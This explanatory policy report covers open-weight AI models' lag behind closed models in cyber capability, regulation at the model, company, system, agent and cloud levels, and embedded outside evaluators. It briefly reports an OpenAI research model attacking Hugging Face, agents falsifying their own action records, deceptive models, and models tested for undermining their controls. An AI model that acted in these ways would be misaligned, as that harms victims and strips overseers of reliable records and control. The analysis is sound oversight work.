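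Epoch AI also warns that the true gap may be larger, since open models tend to do worse on private tests and closed developers do not always release their best models. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also notes that tests could overstate the gap if they run open models through outside hosting companies, which may serve a degraded version. CAISI avoided this problem by running the models on its own cloud servers.

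Moonshot's Kimi K3, which appeared in July, shows how much estimates of open-weight models' lag depend on the measure. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, so by this measure the lag was a little over three months. But Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, close to the 16 that Opus 4.6 reached, which suggests a lag of more than five months.

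Later figures do not show a steady trend. On 16 October, Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, reported a lag of six to seven months for Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 on Epoch AI's hacking index. In November, the testing company Vals compared a DeepSeek model with a restricted OpenAI model in two simulated company networks. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, relaying a WIRED report, says DeepSeek's model achieved 73 per cent of the objectives and OpenAI's 81 per cent. The gap was wider in the harder network, where DeepSeek's model achieved 21 of 31 objectives and OpenAI's achieved 27. On 3 December, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed frontier and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind.

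### What a delay is worth

If open models trail by 4 to 7 months, the new ability that Anthropic withheld with Mythos Preview on 7 April should be openly available between early August and early November. Withholding it gives defenders those 4 to 7 months only if they can use the model from the first day. The roughly 150 organisations that joined Project Glasswing on 2 June, eight weeks later, could expect only two to five months.

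In this case the estimate was roughly right, or perhaps a little pessimistic. When Kimi K3 appeared in July, it could sometimes take over a weakly defended network, but it was much worse than Mythos Preview at writing exploits, the skill that had worried Anthropic most. It scored 32 per cent on ExploitBench, a test built on flaws in the Chrome browser, compared with CAISI's figure of 57 per cent for Mythos Preview. It did not achieve the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice, in any of the 41 tasks.

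By mid-October GLM-5.3 was level with closed models from around the time of the April announcement or slightly before. Later that month, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had written working exploits for six releases of the Firefox browser at about $1,000 each. The model started from security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users, so it did not have to find the flaws itself. This makes a head start less useful to defenders, because publishing a fix may also show attackers where the flaw is.

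Some evidence of how defenders used their time comes from a study of 13 large American companies with access to Mythos Preview, described in a social media post that Mediafax reproduces. With 267 Chinese technology companies as the comparison group, the study found that the 13 companies each disclosed about 36 more flaws per month than expected, on a base of 29. If that rate held for 4 to 7 months, they would have disclosed between 1,900 and 3,300 extra flaws in total. With 26 large companies outside China as the comparison group, the gain was only about 40 per cent, which implies 600 to 1,100 extra flaws over the same period. Anthropic chose the 13 companies, so they may have been unusually good at finding flaws anyway, and the flaws they disclosed were not necessarily repaired.

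The lag between open and closed models could change. AISI warns that its results do not predict how soon open models will match the large jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Another such jump by a closed developer could widen the lag, while theft of the weights could suddenly end it.

Distillation from a closed model's outputs can shorten open-weight models' lag, but perhaps less in dangerous areas. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 was weak at exploits, plausibly because a closed model that refuses to write exploits, or that outsiders cannot use, provides no examples of them to copy. If so, restricting a model keeps it away from attackers and also prevents competitors from training on its outputs.

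Extra inference compute can also shorten open models' lag behind closed ones. Goemans and colleagues consider this a problem because model-level governance largely depends on that lag. At AISI's estimated prices, an attacker could run DeepSeek V4 Pro 71 times for the cost of one attempt with Opus 4.6. But repeated attempts only help if the model can succeed at all, and V4 Pro did worse on The Last Ones than even the older Claude Sonnet 4.5.

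Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses METR's time horizons to estimate the lag at 4.4 months. It also estimates that the length of task a model can handle doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. On those figures the closed frontier leads by 4.4 / 5.5 = 0.8 of a doubling, so its tasks are 2^0.8 ≈ 1.74 times as long. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in

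0.8 / (1/3.9 − 1/5.5) ≈ 11 months

Mozilla's forecast seems unlikely to come true on schedule. The organization campaigns for openness, and the difference between two growth rates is an unreliable basis for a forecast. Epoch AI's general index shows the gap between open and closed models growing slightly, from an average of three months in the period before October 2025 to four months in 2026.

### What model-level rules can still do

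The most useful time to test an open-weight model is before its weights are published, when the developer can still decide to withhold them. Testers should assume that users will remove the safeguards and try to improve the model. Moonshot offered Kimi K3 as a service on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July, so AISI and CAISI had time to release a joint assessment on 23 July, before the weights were published. They warned that the model's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting offensive cyber operations. But they had no power over a company in China, and Callahan (2026), in *Kimi K3 Assisted Offensive Cyber Ops ‘Without Pushback’*, reports that the weights were published within days.

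Moonshot's schedule was a simple form of staged access. A longer stage, lasting several months, would let a developer learn how people misuse the model while it could still block them, and would give defenders a head start. But a foreign developer sets its own schedule, and one that attracts users by being open has little reason to wait while competitors publish.

A company can also publish one model and keep a stronger one closed. OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120b on 5 August 2025, two days before it launched GPT-5 as a closed model. On Epoch AI's index, the open model scores 140.8 and GPT-5 scores 150. Withholding weights restricts access to a model's abilities only until another developer publishes a model as good. Moonshot did so about eight months after GPT-5's launch with Kimi K2.6, which scores 151.6.

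Laws such as the EU's AI Act can bind the original provider even if it is based abroad, but these models may fall below the laws' compute thresholds. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-4.7 and Kimi K2.5, the predecessors of the models discussed here, each took between 4 × 10^24 and 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train. That is below the EU's threshold and far below California's. The European Commission could still designate such a model and order the provider to withdraw it, but it could not retrieve copies already downloaded.

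California's revenue test is an even poorer fit. According to CAISI, Z.ai had a market value of $65 billion in July 2026 but revenue of only $105 million in 2025. At that revenue, it would not count as a large developer under SB 53 even if it trained a model above the threshold. The voluntary measures are no stronger. Z.ai signed the Seoul commitments of 2024 under its old name, but no outside body enforces them, and the American testing framework reportedly leaves out open models.

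Governments can therefore do little through the model itself once a developer abroad has decided to publish it. Their main remaining option is to make society better able to withstand misuse, and they can estimate from the lag how long they have to do so.

### The dispute over openness

Supporters' first argument for open models is ownership. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, describes a Māori broadcaster that builds speech models for a language with almost no commercial market, and East African farmers who diagnose cassava disease on a phone without a signal. He argues that none of them could have rented what they needed. An owner also does not have to worry that the provider will change or discontinue the model. Owners can keep sensitive data in-house, which matters to a hospital or law firm that cannot send its records to another company.

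Open models also compete on price. Cybernews' *Open-weight AI models test cybersecurity defenses* reports that the bank Revolut cut its coding costs by 90 per cent after moving 2,000 engineers from Anthropic's and OpenAI's products to Chinese open-weight models. Without such alternatives, a few American companies would decide what most businesses pay for AI and what they may use it for.

Advocates of restriction find it harder to answer the argument that open models help defenders. Philip Rathle, chief technology officer of the database company Neo4j, points out that Hugging Face used open models to defend itself against OpenAI's agents because it had no access to sufficiently capable closed ones. Projects like Glasswing help the organisations a developer selects, but most potential victims are not selected. Rayan Krishnan, who runs Vals, says low prices also help companies that want to test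 their own systems.

Independent researchers need open weights too, because some safety research requires looking inside a model. AISI says this includes part of its own work. Mazin Gilbert of the Agentic AI Foundation says that when everyone can see a model's flaws, people can also fix them. This is truer of ordinary open-source software than of open-weight models, whose developers rarely publish the training data. Even if a developer fixes a flaw in the next version, attackers can keep using the old one.

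On the other side, Guillaume Princen, Anthropic's head of international business, says open-weight models carry "more risk by definition". He has an obvious interest, since Anthropic sells closed models that compete with open ones. AISI has no such interest and reaches a similar conclusion about highly capable models. It recognises the benefits of openness but calls the risk from releasing these models persistent and irreversible. Clark worries about speed, and writes that the gap between "the controllable frontier and the lawless openly diffused frontier" is shrinking.

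A wave of serious software flaws disclosed in the autumn, which became known as "Black October", made some people reconsider. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, called it the moment when the cyber risks of AI began to materialise. He also thought the strain on emergency security teams looked like "the system working", since people were finding and repairing flaws faster than ever. The events can support either side, because so many disclosures may mean that defenders are succeeding or that attackers have more to exploit.

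According to Mozilla, Washington debated a ban on open models in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. Given the evidence about the lag, rejecting a ban by one country was probably right. By Raschka's measure, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 84 days closer to the frontier than Amazon's Ergo, so blocking Ergo would have deprived American users of a domestic model while denying attackers almost nothing. The case for a ban would be stronger if an American company were about to publish a model well ahead of every Chinese open model, because withholding it could delay attackers by months. It would be stronger still if China also agreed to hold back its most dangerous models, but a general ban would still block useful applications like the cassava app along with harmful ones like exploit writing. A narrower rule would require developers to test for a few specific dangerous abilities before publication and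 would leave the great majority of open models alone.

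## Proposals to regulate companies, systems and agents as well as models

Most of the rules described so far start with the model, and so does a rule that makes developers test a model before publishing it. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) proposed starting with the company. The law would single out a few large developers and regulate their risky activities as a whole, including security, internal use and releases.

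### Why start with the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan's main example of a model-based law is SB 53's predecessor, SB 1047, which California's governor vetoed in 2024. It would have required developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP to submit safety plans and take reasonable care to avoid disasters. OpenAI's o1-mini almost certainly fell below that threshold, yet it beat many frontier models at programming and mathematics because OpenAI had trained it to reason before answering.

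Training compute is also hard to define exactly. A company might use a covered model to discover a better design for neural networks, then train a second model with that design using a tenth of the compute. Lawmakers would have to decide whether the second model is covered too. The European Commission has since settled some such questions for the EU, including which synthetic data counts. Ball and Ramakrishnan expected American states to answer them differently, and companies to arrange their training to stay just below the limit.

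A law could instead cover any model that shows a dangerous ability, such as deceiving people. But if a developer takes on duties only after finding such an ability, it has a reason not to look for one. This is a good argument against relying on a developer's own tests, though it is weaker where an outside agency can test the model without the developer's consent.

Use-based laws regulate what people do with AI, whichever model they use. HB 1709, which Texas legislators considered in early 2025, would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI systems that materially affect a person's access to things such as jobs, loans or insurance. It defined a decision so broadly that a company advertising a job on social media might have had to assess the platform's algorithm, because the algorithm determines who sees the advertisement. The bill would have burdened many ordinary businesses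 but done little about a model that had learned during training to deceive people, because a business that buys such a model can rarely detect or fix the problem.

Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample law covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The figure is illustrative, and a legislature could count spending on compute alone. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks, which regulators supervise as institutions because a failure inside a bank can make a safe financial product risky overnight. Drugs rarely become more dangerous after they leave the factory, so regulators can approve them one at a time.

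A spending trigger would cover several dangers that a compute threshold misses. A company might run hundreds of small models together, let a foreign spy steal a secret training method, or use an unreleased model to trade on financial markets. In another of the paper's examples, a company has one model that is a very capable agent but lacks knowledge of how to make biological weapons, and a weaker model that has it. A regulator who tested them separately might find neither alarming, but the company could combine them.

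The trigger would also cover a developer that spends heavily but has too little revenue to face SB 53's heaviest duties. Covered companies could report at regular intervals, so the law would not have to define when a changed model becomes a new one.

However, the trigger determines only which companies are covered. Ball and Ramakrishnan leave open whether those companies should only publish information or face inspections as intensive as those at nuclear power plants, and say they may disagree with each other about it. Unlike rules that start at release, their proposal would have covered OpenAI while it was training the research model that later attacked Hugging Face. Whether that would have prevented the attack depends on duties the paper does not specify.

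One objection is that a company could divide its research among subsidiaries so that each spends less than $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and bank regulators already have ways to treat related companies as one, and that so few companies work at the frontier that such a division would be obvious. They have more trouble with dangerous models from smaller companies, and admit they have no very good answer if such models spread widely. Strict limits on who may possess a powerful model would threaten personal liberty and might not work without other countries' cooperation. Smaller companies' models are the more serious problem for the proposal, because open-weight models now trail the frontier by months.

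### Is safety a property of a model?

Ball and Ramakrishnan write that safety is often best understood as a property of the systems and processes around a model. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor had earlier made the stronger claim that safety is not a property of models. For example, an office manager and a fraudster could use a model to write the same polite email asking people to open an attachment, and nothing in the model would distinguish the two uses. If all risks were like this one, testing a model alone could not establish whether it was safe, and most precautions would belong elsewhere, such as in email filters.

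Goemans and colleagues claim only that model-level rules are insufficient and need other measures to complement them.

The stronger claim works well for harms that depend on the user's intent, but less well for others. If a model cannot write a working exploit even with good tools, nobody can use it to write one, whatever their intent. A tendency to deceive may also arise in training and carry over into every product built on the model, a point Ball and Ramakrishnan themselves make against use-based laws. The case for regulating companies, systems and agents depends only on the weaker claim, which the evidence in earlier sections supports.

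### Outside evaluators inside the companies

Some voluntary oversight of whole companies has already begun. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risk from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, and METR assessed a fixed month instead of waiting for a model release.

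*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Miles Brundage and others, calls for rigorous outside assessment of the leading companies' safety and security practices. Goemans and colleagues cite it for the view that a company's structure, incentives and culture strongly affect how it handles risk. An audit with that scope could go further than those Illinois will require, which check whether a company follows its own framework.

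According to *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke et al., 2026), Dario Amodei committed Anthropic in September 2026 to giving outside evaluators permanent access like an employee's, and Sam Altman made the same commitment for OpenAI. Apollo Research, which tests whether models work against their developers, explains the reasoning for such evaluators in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). It points out that testing a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the trouble began much earlier. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model.

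Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that a METR team had begun receiving this access. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public. These redactions can still matter a great deal, as Anthropic's cuts to METR's October assessment showed. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, has less access and needs approval to publish.

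Anthropic says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Its choice of the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator fits this principle poorly. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic will pay for the work and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. Accenture is probably too large to depend on Anthropic, but it has a commercial reason to keep Anthropic happy. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

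OpenAI followed on 16 November with four organisations, listed in its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* as Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors. METR will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire, which analyses the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers but will also publish findings, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

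Access is more limited than at Anthropic. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, summarising a TechCrunch report, says that Apollo can examine only agreed claims, models and periods, and can speak only to employees OpenAI has authorised, though it may suggest others. OpenAI may withhold information for security or commercial reasons, but has agreed not to withhold it merely because it is unfavourable. Terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) also bar Apollo from publishing what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

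Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that none of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees (Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)). OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, welcomes the programme but concludes that it does not meet Altman's September pledge. The published terms support him, since they include a list of approved colleagues, which an ordinary employee would not need.

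Even an evaluator with complete access could not stop a dangerous test. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare embedded evaluators with bank supervisors, who do not depend on the bank for their pay, can move from asking questions to giving orders, and can act if the bank ignores them. They propose paying evaluators from a pooled fund and giving them the power to halt any action on a short, published list, such as allowing agents to operate outside a sandbox. A company could grant this power by contract, without waiting for a law.

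A regulator with such a power may still not use it. Switzerland's financial regulator had expressed concerns about Credit Suisse for years but never used its strongest powers before the bank collapsed in 2023. The power to stop a test is also of little use to an evaluator who misses the warning signs, which is a good argument for giving evaluators access to staff and their messages.

### Systems, agents and cloud providers

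To address systems gain, Goemans and colleagues would also place duties on companies that build products on a model, often one made by another company. If a product is much more capable than the model alone, its provider could test it for dangerous abilities and add safeguards, as frontier developers do now. The model's developer would explain what its own tests had covered. Product liability and consumer protection laws already give product providers some responsibilities. The main obstacle is that a regulator would have to pick out a few powerful systems from a huge number of language-learning apps, legal assistants and customer service agents.

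Agent governance concerns what people delegate to AI agents and how those agents interact. Developers and users would limit what each agent can access, give it a traceable identity, and follow common rules for communication between agents. Rosenbacke and colleagues would also require every agent to have a named owner, a written purpose, and an expiry date after which the agent stops unless someone renews it. A separate system would record each agent's actions so that the agent could not falsify its own record, as some agents did in July.

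These measures address the systems gain from agents working together and what Goemans and colleagues call diffusion effects, which arise when many deployed systems interact. For instance, trading agents could react to each other and destabilise a market. Criminals will try to avoid using agent identities, and the identities help only if other websites and services check them, which requires shared technical standards. Many organisations may not know which agents they are running. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite a 2026 survey in which 82 per cent of respondents had found unapproved agents, but the survey was done for a company that sells control tools, and they advise treating it as rough.

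Cloud governance addresses inference gain, because the companies that rent out computers may notice when an attacker runs a model for an unusually long time. They could verify their customers' identities, search for dangerous content, or look for unusual patterns of computation. These methods all raise privacy problems. Some customers also use confidential computing, which prevents the provider from reading their data while it is being processed.

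Goemans and colleagues think the methods are most promising in combination. A hypothetical example illustrates why. Suppose that 10 of a provider's 100,000 customers are preparing attacks. A content filter that catches 9 of them but wrongly flags 1 per cent of the other customers produces about 1,000 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real. The provider could investigate only those flagged customers whose use of computation has also risen sharply. If 80 per cent of the flagged attackers but only 5 per cent of the flagged innocent customers fit that description, about 7 attackers and 50 innocent customers remain. About one alarm in eight is then real, which might justify inspecting some records, but the provider would miss three attackers.

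That calculation assumes that an attack requires noticeably more computation than ordinary work. This is doubtful, because an attempt at AISI's simulated attack costs far less than many legitimate businesses spend on computation. The method would work better against someone who runs thousands of attempts, but that person could spread the attempts across several providers.

These measures do little about asset gain. Usually only the holder of the restricted asset, often a government, can test what a model can do with it. Goemans and colleagues suggest that developers work with national security agencies on such tests, but expect the results to be hard to generalise.

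### When prevention fails

Societal resilience means making society better able to withstand and recover from harm. It is the only approach that works against an attacker who uses an open-weight model on their own hardware. The duties fall on governments and the people who run hospitals, power grids and laboratories, most of whom have no part in developing AI.

For example, someone who uses a model to get instructions for making a biological weapon still needs materials. The US government's AI Action Plan requires federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen orders carefully, which makes dangerous sequences harder to obtain. Screening could also reduce the harm from asset gain, because it works even if an attacker has combined a model with private biological data. It would help more if every supplier screened orders, since an attacker can choose one that does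 not.

AISI's research programme on resilience includes the risk of autonomous agents destabilising financial markets. Ball and Ramakrishnan think massive investment in protecting critical infrastructure would be amply justified if dangerous models spread widely, and they expect frontier models to help with the defence. The main obstacle is that this work is expensive and slow, as the backlog of unrepaired flaws from Project Glasswing showed.

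### One coding agent under each approach

Goemans and colleagues give the example of a third-party coding assistant that is significantly more capable than its base model. Suppose a frontier developer finds in testing that its model can write working exploits for 5 out of 100 software flaws, well below the level at which the company would restrict it. A start-up then builds a programming agent on the model, adding a debugger, a search tool and a program that checks every attempt. The agent succeeds on 45 of the same 100 flaws. The start-up has done no training of its own and spends $20 million a year on research and development. A customer uses the agent to break into a hospital's network.

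| Approach | Who has the main duty | What they would do | Main weakness in this case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The model's developer | Test the model and monitor it after release | The test before release missed what the scaffold added |
| Company | The developer, if it spends over $1 billion | Manage and report risks across the company | The start-up spends 2 per cent of the threshold |
| Use | Organisations that use AI for regulated purposes | Assess the effects of those uses | The attacker ignores the law |
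| System | The start-up | Test the finished agent and add safeguards | It may not know that its agent needs such tests |
| Agent | The start-up and its customer | Limit the agent's access and keep a record of its actions | A malicious customer will try to remove the limits |
| Cloud | The company that runs the model | Identify customers and watch for misuse | An attack may look like ordinary security work |
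| Resilience | The hospital and its software suppliers | Repair flaws and prepare for an attack | Repairs may come too late |

The start-up seems the best choice for the main duty, because it created the new ability and can test the finished agent. But it would need the developer's help to do this properly, since a small company is unlikely to have experts in cyberattacks. The developer should also keep some responsibility, because it can watch how the agent uses the model and withdraw access. Under the EU's guidelines, the start-up would not become the provider of a modified model, because it has not retrained the model, and national authorities would mostly supervise its product.

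If the start-up ran an open-weight model on rented computers, the developer could not monitor the agent or withdraw access. The start-up's duty would then matter more, and the cloud provider might be the only other company able to notice an attack. If the attacker copied the scaffold and ran everything on their own machines, none of the companies could intervene, and the hospital would depend on its own defences and the police.

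### Objections to adding more rules

The objection that regulation protects incumbents applies differently at each level. Licences for frontier developers could protect the existing leaders, because a new company would need approval before competing with them. A high spending threshold avoids much of this problem by exempting smaller companies. System-level rules are harder to design fairly, because they would apply to small companies like the start-up in the example, which such a threshold would exempt. A regulator could limit the burden by requiring a short screening test first, and a full evaluation only if the agent greatly outperforms its base model at something dangerous.

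Company-level rules can also become a box-ticking exercise. A developer might set up a risk committee that meets every month but never changes a decision. Rosenbacke and colleagues would therefore ask each company for evidence that its controls work, including how many decisions changed after someone challenged them and whether anyone has used or tested the power to stop. A company could still manipulate this evidence, for instance by recording trivial challenges. An outside evaluator who can read the records and speak privately to staff would be more likely to notice.

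Another worry is that so many layers will spread regulators thin and let each company blame the others. In the coding example, the developer could blame the start-up's scaffold, the start-up could blame the developer's safety tests, and both could blame the customer. Goemans and colleagues reply that governments should prepare alternatives before model-level rules have clearly failed, and say they do not expect every proposal to be practical at once. This is a stronger argument for research and trials than for seven sets of binding rules. Legislators could reduce the confusion by giving one company the main duty for each kind of test and requiring the others to supply information.

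Surveillance is the most serious objection to monitoring by cloud providers. The same records that reveal an attack could expose a company's trade secrets or a journalist's sources, and a government might later demand the records for other purposes. Goemans and colleagues suggest automated systems that keep and open records only after a precise filter detects a particular kind of misuse, such as work on a pathogen. They still doubt that monitoring on the necessary scale would be legally and commercially viable. Checking the identity of customers who rent very large amounts of computing power would intrude less, but it would miss an attacker with a small budget and a good scaffold.
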